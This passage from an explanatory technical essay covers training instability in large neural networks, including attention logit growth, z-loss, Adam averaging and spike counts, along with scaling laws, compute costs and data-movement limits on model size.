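Training cannot easily undo this. The slope of an attention weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is 0.20 when the weight is 73 per cent and 0.00005 when it is 99.995 per cent. Small changes to the queries and keys therefore have almost no effect until one token overtakes another and attention shifts abruptly to it. Djolonga and colleagues found that the loss and the gradients became unstable once attention had collapsed like this.

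The logits can grow quickly because they depend on the product of two weight matrices. The network computes queries as q = W_Q x and keys as k = W_K x, so doubling both matrices makes every logit four times larger. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that this explains the growth, since the queries and keys in their tests became longer but not better aligned.

The remedy, qk-layernorm, normalises the queries and keys before multiplying them:

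a = softmax[ LN(XW_Q) · LN(XW_K)ᵀ / √d ]

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector of d numbers to a length of about √d. The dot product of two such vectors is at most d, so the logit is at most √d. In the 22-billion-parameter model, queries and keys have 128 numbers each, so the limit is about 11. Learned scale factors can raise the limit, but the network can no longer reach enormous logits just by enlarging W_Q and W_K.

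With this change the 8-billion-parameter model trained without diverging, and the team then trained the 22-billion-parameter model for 177,000 steps. Earlier vision transformers had avoided the problem by using lower learning rates as the models grew, going from 0.001 to 0.0004, whereas Djolonga and colleagues could keep theirs at 0.001. Depth probably did not cause the instability, because the 22-billion-parameter model has 48 layers and the earlier 4-billion-parameter model has 56. The larger model is more than three times as wide.

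### Drifting output logits

A language model's last layer produces one logit y for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies both exp(yᵢ) and Z by exp(c), so the probabilities exp(yᵢ)/Z do not change. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so it does not constrain the overall level of the logits. In some runs the logits drift until they are very negative, and the loss then diverges. According to Wortsman and colleagues, this happens towards the end of training.

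Rounding may contribute to the instability. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a huge range but keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If logits drift to around −100 and are stored in bfloat16, the format can't represent differences smaller than 0.5 between them.

PaLM's team introduced a penalty known as z-loss, which adds a small term to the loss:

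total loss = −log p(correct token) + 0.0001 · (log Z)²

The extra term is smallest when log Z is 0. Z is then 1, and every logit equals the logarithm of its probability. If all the logits fall by 10, the penalty is only 0.01, but if they fall by 100 it is 1, which is large for a language model whose loss is around 2 or 3. The penalty therefore hardly affects normal training but strongly resists a large drift in the logits. It does not prevent fast spikes, which occurred many times while PaLM was training.

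### Out-of-date averages in Adam

Adam's two running averages, m for the gradient g and u for the squared gradient, determine each step. With learning rate η, a weight w changes as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

u ← β₂u + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√u + ε)

ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. When the gradient is steady, m and √u are nearly equal and the weight moves by about η per step, however large or small the gradient is. β₂ determines how far back the average of squared gradients reaches. At 0.999 it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and at 0.95 roughly the last 20.

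Problems arise when a gradient that has long been small suddenly becomes large. Suppose β₁ = 0.9 and the gradient jumps from 0.001 to 0.1 and stays there. With β₂ = 0.999, u still mostly reflects the old, small gradients, so Adam divides by too small a number. The first step after the jump is 3.3 times the normal size, and within a dozen steps the size reaches 6.6 times normal. With β₂ = 0.95, u adjusts quickly and no step exceeds 1.1 times the normal size. An oversized step across a whole layer can be enough to make the loss jump.

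Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, looked for this instability in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They trained models with up to a billion parameters for 20,000 steps each, changing one factor at a time. Loss spikes increased with model size, batch size and learning rate. Lowering the optimizer's β₂ from 0.999 reduced the spikes and could remove them, although too low a value slowed learning.

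The team also measured how out of date the average was, using

RMS = √(mean of g²/u)

over all the weights in a layer. This is close to 1 when u is accurate. In the layer that first converts image patches into numbers, 28 of 30 loss spikes came one to eight steps after a jump in this measure. The chance of a spike falling in that window by coincidence was about 1 per cent. No other layer gave such a warning. Dividing a layer's learning rate by the RMS whenever it rose above 1 removed the spikes in the largest model, and gave better accuracy than gradient clipping did.

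This is good evidence about CLIP, because the warning came before the spike and the remedy acted on the suspected cause. It does not fully carry over to large language models. Molybog and colleagues used β₂ = 0.95 in all four of their runs, and the OPT team also used it, but both still had unstable training.

Molybog and colleagues propose a different failure, which begins with gradients that are too small. In their 546-billion-parameter model, gradients in the earliest layers were orders of magnitude smaller than in later ones, and in four layers they were well below ε. If a gradient is 10⁻¹⁰ and ε is 10⁻⁸, the update is about a hundredth of its normal size, so the layer practically stops changing. The explanation then runs as follows:

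1. Because the layer has stopped changing and the batches are very large, its gradients are nearly the same at every step.
2. The rest of the network keeps learning, until an unusual batch calls for a change in the stuck layer and lifts its gradients above ε.
3. ε no longer holds the layer back. All its weights move by nearly a full step at once, which makes the next gradients larger still.
4. The gradients become large and varied, Adam's averages recover, and the loss usually falls again.

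This would explain why skipping a batch helped at Google, because skipping removes the event that starts the chain reaction. The measurements partly fit this explanation. Gradients in the early layers rose one step before the loss did, and the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models had no layers in the suspicious state.

The theoretical argument for step 3 is weaker. Molybog and colleagues claim that a full step of this kind, which depends only on the sign of each gradient, points in a direction almost unrelated to the gradient. But if the gradients in a layer follow a normal distribution, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the step still points mostly downhill. The claim holds only when a few weights have much larger gradients than the rest. The theory also does not explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover.

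A third explanation concerns the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss is roughly ½λw², and plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. Training therefore diverges when ηλ exceeds 2. Each step flips the sign of w and makes it a tenth smaller if ηλ is 1.9, but a tenth larger if ηλ is 2.1. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues summarise research in which training moves into steeper and steeper valleys until it passes this limit. The loss then spikes, the weights move to a flatter region, and the process starts again.

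Adam has a similar limit on curvature. When β₂ is high, training returns below the limit through a spike. When β₂ is low, Adam's average adjusts instead and no spike occurs. This theory and the theory of out-of-date averages therefore both predict that lowering β₂ helps, so an improvement from lowering it is not enough on its own to tell which theory is right. High curvature is also not a reliable sign that training will diverge. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) trained a small transformer whose curvature in the steepest directions was 5 to 14 per cent above the limit, and it did not diverge.

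### Spike counts in K2-Horizon

Until recently, outsiders had to rely on developers' descriptions of the worst moments in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, applies the same definition of a spike to six language models. The project is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. A spike begins when the loss rises above its recent level by more than five times its usual fluctuation. A rollback means the team returned to a checkpoint before the latest one, and spikes in the training it abandoned are listed in a separate column.

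| Model | Peak learning rate | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on abandoned stretches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.0008 | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B (4B active) | 0.0004 | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
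| 375B (23B active) | 0.00014 | 450,000 | 154 | 222 | 40 | 8.9 |

The largest model needed the most rollbacks relative to the length of its training run, but the 7B model was the second least stable. In the final run alone, the 7B model had 37 spikes per 100,000 steps and the 375B model had 34.

Two pairs of models allow a closer comparison because they trained on identical batches. The 7B had about a fifth as many parameters as the 32B and four times as many spikes in the final run, although its learning rate was twice as high. The 3.7B and the 36B also had the same learning rate. The 36B, a mixture-of-experts model, had almost ten times as many backbone parameters, not counting embeddings, and about a quarter more active ones. It had 30 spikes, compared with 225 for the 3.7B. These two models differ in architecture, so this does not show that size makes training more stable, but the larger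 model did not have more spikes in either pair.

The 375B also lacked the grouped normalisation used in the four models from 3.7B to 36B. Ordinary normalisation of a layer's d values can leave a single value as large as √d, which is about 78 in the 375B. Normalising the values in two or four separate groups lowers this limit to between 32 and 36 in the four smaller models. The K2-Horizon team credits this grouping with substantially better stability. The 0.9B was stable without grouping, but it is narrow enough that its limit is only 39.

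The team trained the 375B model in two phases, with 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in the first and 4.6 in the second. The model stayed the same size, but between the phases the team changed the data mix, discarded Adam's running averages and raised the learning rate again from near zero. One or more of these changes, or simply the later stage of training, may explain the threefold drop in rollbacks.

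Some spikes recurred when the team replayed the same steps. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. After the team rolled back to step 196,000, training passed that point without a spike. A similar problem arose near step 200,520. The team restarted training from the same checkpoint more than forty times before getting past it by rolling back to an earlier one. As with PaLM, the spikes depended on the state of the model as well as the data.

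Most of the 375B's spikes were brief, and half of those that remained from its first phase lasted four steps or fewer. There was almost no warning from the size of the gradient, which rose only in the last ten steps before a spike. Spikes continued until late in training in every model except the 0.9B, where 91 per cent came in the first 40 per cent of the run. The 0.9B was also the only model whose learning rate fell during this stage of training. The K2-Horizon team suspects that the other models kept spiking because their learning rates stayed at their peak.

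Larger models have trained more smoothly. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks and no unrecoverable loss spikes while training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes at all for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Moonshot used a different optimiser, Muon, and limited the attention logits by scaling down an attention head's query and key weights whenever its largest logit passed 100.

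### Why size is hard to isolate

Larger training runs usually differ from smaller ones in more than parameter count. From the smallest to the largest of Meta's four models, the parameter count rose 78-fold, the batch size 32-fold and the number of layers more than threefold, while the learning rate fell to a fifth. In the CLIP experiments, increasing the batch size alone caused more spikes. Molybog and colleagues also theorize that depth and batch size cause spikes, and that parameter count matters only because it tends to rise with them. Their four runs show that something about very large training runs causes spikes, but they don't identify the cause.

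The number format caused some of the early trouble. OPT-175B stored its weights in float16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Float16 training multiplies the loss by a large scaling factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and halves the factor whenever a gradient overflows. The OPT team found that this factor collapsed towards zero when the loss diverged. According to Wortsman and colleagues in their work on CLIP, BLOOM, an open multilingual model of about the same size, diverged in every float16 run and became stable only when its developers switched to bfloat16. At least in BLOOM's case, developers could fix the instability without making the model smaller.

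Zhang and colleagues also planned a higher peak learning rate for OPT-175B (0.00012) than they used for their 66-billion-parameter model (0.00008), although larger models normally need lower rates. In preliminary experiments, the K2-Horizon team found that the best rate falls roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 100 times as many should use a tenth of the learning rate.

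Even the CLIP result, the cleanest evidence that size itself matters, does not separate the effect of size from that of the learning rate. With a fixed learning rate, a larger model trains further above its best rate, so the extra spikes might come from its size or from a rate that no longer suits it. The same ambiguity underlies later experiments in which researchers caused slow divergence in very small transformers by raising the learning rate.

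Models also differ in their training data and the length of their training runs. The OPT team left out parts of a large text collection partly because those parts caused jumps in the gradients of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters. Molybog and colleagues noted that developers had reported the kind of instability seen in PaLM only in models trained on about a trillion tokens. A longer run is more likely to include a batch that destabilizes training, and large models usually have the longest runs.

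Controlled comparisons are possible but usually much smaller. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) compares ordinary attention, normalised queries and keys, and a new alternative at five sizes from 190 million to 7 billion parameters. At each size, the three versions use the same data order, starting seed and optimiser. The 7-billion-parameter models train on 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what K2-Horizon's 7B received, so a failure that takes hundreds of thousands of steps to develop would not appear.

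Instability also set training back less than the loss curves suggest. The longest rollback of the 375B model discarded 4,217 steps, under 1 per cent of its training. PaLM, OPT-175B and the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer all finished training too. Developers lost time and had to watch their runs closely, but the remedies that worked were mostly lower learning rates, safer number formats or extra normalisation, none of which required a smaller model.

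## The view that compute and data costs held size back

People who hold the cost view think that, despite training instability, a team with enough money could have trained most of the larger networks that nobody built. They think the results would not have justified the data and computing time.

### AlexNet's shortage of data

Each photograph in AlexNet's training set belongs to one of 1,000 categories, so its label carries about 10 bits. The 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, and AlexNet has 61 million parameters, or about five per bit. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the labels did not constrain the parameters enough to prevent considerable overfitting.

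The AlexNet team's main remedy for overfitting was to make more training images from the ones they had. At each step, the program cut a random 224 × 224 pixel square from a 256 × 256 photograph and used either the square or its mirror image. With 32 × 32 positions and two orientations, this made the training set 2,048 times larger. Images cut from the same photograph were nearly identical, so they helped much less than 2,048 times as many photographs would have. Even so, the team wrote that without them, overfitting would have forced it to use much smaller networks.

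The second remedy, dropout, sets each output of a layer to zero with a probability of one half at every training step, so that no neuron can depend on particular others. The team applied it to the first two fully connected layers, which hold 89 per cent of AlexNet's parameters. The extra images added almost no training time, because the computer's main processor prepared them while the GPUs worked. Dropout, however, roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, so training a large network with it took more compute.

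Training time also limited the network's size. A small four-layer network reached a given training error six times faster with AlexNet's rule of replacing negative numbers with zero than with an older function, the hyperbolic tangent. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older function. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, its training run of five to six days would have taken about a month.

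A shortage of labels would help explain why image classifiers stopped growing while language models grew rapidly. People had to label ImageNet's photographs by hand, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token, so ordinary text already contains the right answers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* on 20 million web documents linked from Reddit, about 23 billion tokens in all, and saw no overfitting except possibly in the largest models. But the shortage of labels did not strictly limit size, since VGG-16 had more than twice as many parameters as AlexNet and did much better with about the same number of photographs.

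### Why cost rises faster than size

If a larger network needs proportionally more data, training compute rises with the square of the parameter count N. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is 120N² FLOP.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

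where the peak speed is in FLOP per second and utilisation is the share of it that training achieves. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit formats. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for a slightly weaker version of the chip, and the figures below use 35 per cent. In mid-October 2026, companies were renting H100s for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That works out at $2.20 per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

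| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 96 | $260 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 9,600 | $26,000 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 960,000 | $2.6 million |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 96 million | $260 million |

AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP would cost about a dollar at this rate. The table's amounts are rough, since the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour and a utilisation of 15 per cent would more than double every figure. Neither changes the hundredfold step between rows, which depends only on the assumption that data must grow in proportion to size.

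### How to divide a compute budget

Researchers disagreed about that assumption between 2020 and 2022. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with plenty of data and training time, doubling a model's parameters lowers its loss by about 5 per cent. Ten times the compute, allocated optimally, lowers the loss by 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, but they found no size in their data at which growth stopped helping.

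They also estimated how the best model size N and the best number of tokens D change with the compute budget C:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The team estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Large models learn more from each token, so the team advised training very large models and stopping long before the loss levelled off. By this estimate, training a model with ten times the parameters takes only 23 times the compute.

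Developers seem to have followed this advice. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Google DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG was larger, at 530 billion parameters, but trained on 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind after training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. In another, they fitted the formula

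L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. With compute fixed at 6ND, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where moving compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

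It follows that N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The team's three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent near 0.5, ten times the parameters need about a hundred times the compute.

The team tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about as much compute as Gopher. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. The formula shows why the smaller model should have a lower loss. The figures here use constants from a later refit by Epoch AI, in which E is 1.817.

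| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for finite size | Penalty for finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which raises its predicted loss by 0.031, but it was trained on enough extra data that its predicted loss is still 0.057 lower than Gopher's. That difference is small, but by the same formula, about half of Gopher's compute would have been enough to reach Gopher's loss.

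Chinchilla performed much better than Gopher on benchmarks. It answered 67.6 per cent of the questions in MMLU correctly, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher and 43.9 per cent for GPT-3. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, it averaged 65.1 per cent against 54.4 per cent for Gopher, and did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks.

This was a single comparison between two large models, which differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokeniser and an improved version of the Adam optimiser, which lowered its loss. It was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material, although Hoffmann and colleagues gave most weight to tests where they thought this mattered less. These differences probably account for part of Chinchilla's lead, but Gopher had four times as many parameters and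 should have performed much better than Chinchilla if size were the best use of compute.

### Why the two scaling laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule used by Kaplan and colleagues had made short training runs look worse than they needed to. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run. A model that stopped early therefore never reached the low rates at which the loss falls fastest.

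In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then changed one thing at a time.

| Change, added to those above it | Exponent a in N ∝ C^a | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020 method) | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
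| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88 and then corrected it for their batch size. Most of the gap came from errors that affected small models more than large ones. Leaving out the last layer understated the compute of the largest models by about 10 per cent and that of the smallest by about 90 per cent. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to complete it. Both errors made small models seem to need a lot of data, so data requirements seemed to grow slowly with size.

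Matching the learning-rate decay to each run made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential. In the last row, Porian and colleagues dropped the decay and still matched the Chinchilla exponent.

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count left out embeddings, which hardly matter in a large model but make up much of a small one. When Pearce and Song removed embeddings from the Chinchilla formula and simulated models in the size range of the 2020 study, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. The two explanations overlap, since both concern parts of the network that weigh most in small models, and both teams reject the explanation based on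 learning-rate decay.

Porian and colleagues report that the 2020 scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what GPT-3 received. Part of the rapid growth in model size between 2018 and 2022 therefore came from overestimating the benefit of larger models, and cost limited the size of these models less than it should have.

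The Chinchilla formula may itself be wrong at today's scale. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, point out that it simply adds the two penalties, as if the benefit of more data did not depend on model size. In their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the formula allows. They raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

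If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On Meta's own set of models, the new version cut the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent for runs much larger than those used in the fit, but on another team's set it cut the error only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. At the largest compute budgets, the two formulas differ by a factor of 100 in the best number of tokens per parameter, which at a fixed budget means a tenfold difference in the best model size. The squared relationship between model size and compute in the table above is therefore a reasonable guide up to the size of Chinchilla, but a much weaker one for models with trillions of parameters.

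### How running costs favour smaller models

Chinchilla was also about four times cheaper to run than Gopher, because running a dense model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. If customers process T tokens over a model's lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT

Running a model therefore costs as much as training it once T is three times D. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens.

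A developer who expects many customers can save money by training a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests. By the refitted formula, a 35-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla's loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training would take 30 per cent more compute, but each token served would take half as much. The smaller model would therefore use less compute in total after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. It would become cheaper even sooner, because GPUs usually have lower utilisation when running models than when training them.

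The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 tokens per parameter as the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Kimi K2 trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 670. Both are mixture-of-experts models, for which the best ratio may differ, but such long training is consistent with the shift towards smaller frontier models after GPT-4.

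### Training compute and its cost since 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 well-known systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, close to the rate at which chips improved, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022.

That acceleration fits poorly with the view that developers could not afford the compute to train larger networks. Compute that doubles every six months grows about 4,000-fold in six years, yet parameter counts barely grew from 2012 to 2018. Developers could evidently afford much more computation but used it for other things, such as the extra arithmetic per parameter in ResNets. The slow growth in parameter counts therefore cannot be explained by a lack of money, but it can be explained if adding parameters brought little benefit.

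Sevilla and colleagues also identified a separate group of systems that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time. The group began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the compute used to train systems in the group doubled about every ten months. Large corporations trained these systems, and the team presumed that bigger budgets made them possible. The team separated these systems from the rest by judgement and was not confident in the distinction.

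Some researchers expected rising costs to stop the growth in compute. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2022 report by Lohn and Musser, who extrapolated an earlier estimate that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that growth could not continue at that rate and might already be slowing. They were right about the rate, but Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

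Costs have risen more slowly than compute because each operation has become cheaper. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs at cloud rental prices had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.1 to 3.1. Its preferred method instead counts electricity and the wear on the developer's own hardware. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, by which time the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That was roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling every year. At the October rental price, Grok 4's compute would cost about $1.1 billion, so the choice of method changes the estimate by as much as a year or two of growth does.

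The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released accounted for about 10 per cent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model to hardware, 29 to 49 per cent to research staff, and 2 to 6 per cent to energy.

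Total spending has grown even faster than the cost of single runs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of this pays for running models rather than training them. Even so, Grok 4's compute could train a dense model with 2 trillion parameters, nearly four times the size of PaLM, at 20 tokens per parameter.

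### What universities can afford

Cost did not keep university researchers from training the largest networks of 2012 and 2013. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the leading contest in computer vision with a network they trained in less than a week on two gaming GPUs. A year later Coates and colleagues trained a network with 11 billion parameters on 64 such GPUs.

Grok 4's training run used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet's. The tests by Porian and colleagues, who came mostly from universities and public research institutes, show what researchers can do on an academic budget. Their largest compute budget was 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost about $56 at the rental price above. They could run hundreds of such experiments and explain a disagreement between two leading companies, but they had to extrapolate by a factor of 23,000 to reach Chinchilla's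 compute.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 10-billion-parameter model costs about as much as a modest piece of laboratory equipment, and the final run of a 100-billion-parameter model costs $2.6 million. If the final run accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of compute spending, as it did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the project's total compute spending would be roughly $11 million to $27 million. A few universities can afford that. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, for example, trained K2-Horizon's largest model, which has 375 billion parameters in total and 23 billion active. But Epoch AI expects the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

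### Whether cost can set a threshold

The main objection to the cost view is that prices keep falling, so cost can delay a model of a given size but can't rule it out. Training compute rises with the square of model size, so if a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, a fixed budget pays for twice as many parameters every four years. The record of large runs fits this. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

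Falling prices have not reduced spending either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cost of compute was falling sharply but usage was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising. Spending cannot grow this quickly indefinitely. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that producing compute at a markedly faster rate would require dramatic changes to the economy. This limits the pace of growth, but it does not show that any particular parameter count is too large.

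A physical limit on how fast data can move within and between chips could create something closer to a threshold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a training run can get if it must finish within three months. A larger run then needs more GPUs, and each GPU gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers in and out of memory. When d halves, the GPU does half as much arithmetic for every number it moves, and below some size it spends most of its time waiting for data.

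Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with 2024 technology, utilisation would start to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which explains the work, gives 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or a dense model with around 15 trillion parameters. This second figure is 40 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year, developers would reach it a little over two years after Grok 4, towards the end of 2027.

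Beyond that point a developer can still train larger models by wasting more of the hardware, until signals cannot travel between chips fast enough. A model with N parameters and 20N tokens, trained in batches of B tokens, needs 20N/B steps. In each step the data passes through every layer forwards and backwards, and the GPUs have to exchange results about four times per layer. If each exchange takes at least t seconds and the model has ℓ layers, the run can finish in time T only if

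(20N/B) × 4ℓt ≤ T

Epoch AI assumes batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, so each training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. A model with 400 trillion parameters would need 2 billion steps, which would take 100 days however many GPUs the developer bought. This "latency wall" is at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

These limits depend heavily on how large a batch can be. Larger batches mean fewer steps and more work to share among the GPUs, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the parameter count. Shortly before they published, another group measured faster growth, roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. In their model, using that rate raises the point at which utilisation starts to fall by a factor of 150, to about 3 × 10³⁰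 FLOP. Shallower models or longer training runs would also raise the limit, but developers avoid longer runs, mainly because a model can be obsolete by the time it is finished.

Cost would probably become a problem at about the same point. At the October 2026 rental price, a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost $44 billion, nearly all that OpenAI committed to compute for the year. The run would occupy more than 7 million H100s for three months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A dense model trained with that much compute would also need about 300 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, nine times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. Data movement may limit the models of the late 2020s, but it cannot explain why image classifiers stayed near 100 million parameters or why language models shrank after GPT-4.

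## Do small networks fail in the same way as large ones?

Developers first saw most of these instabilities in large models, which suggests that size caused them. But a small network might fail in the same way if its learning rate were high enough. If so, making a network larger only narrows the range of settings that work, and there is no particular size at which training becomes hard. If some failures never occur in small networks, even at extreme settings, there may be such a threshold. The answer also matters in practice, because researchers can study a failure with little compute only if a small model reproduces it.

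### Measuring sensitivity to the learning rate

Wortsman and colleagues tested this in the study that traced slow divergence to growing logits. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on web text. Most had between 2.4 million and 1.2 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and a few had 4.8 billion. A standard run took 100,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens. The team compared seven peak learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3. The highest was 2,500 times the peak rate planned for OPT-175B.

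To compare models of different sizes, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as

S = average over learning rates η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ* is the lowest final loss at any of the rates, and ℓ₀ is the loss before training. The minimum counts a run that diverges as no worse than an untrained network, which stops one such run from dominating the average. The vocabulary had 32,101 tokens, so an untrained network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 32,101, or about 10.4.

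Two invented models show how the measure behaves.

| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
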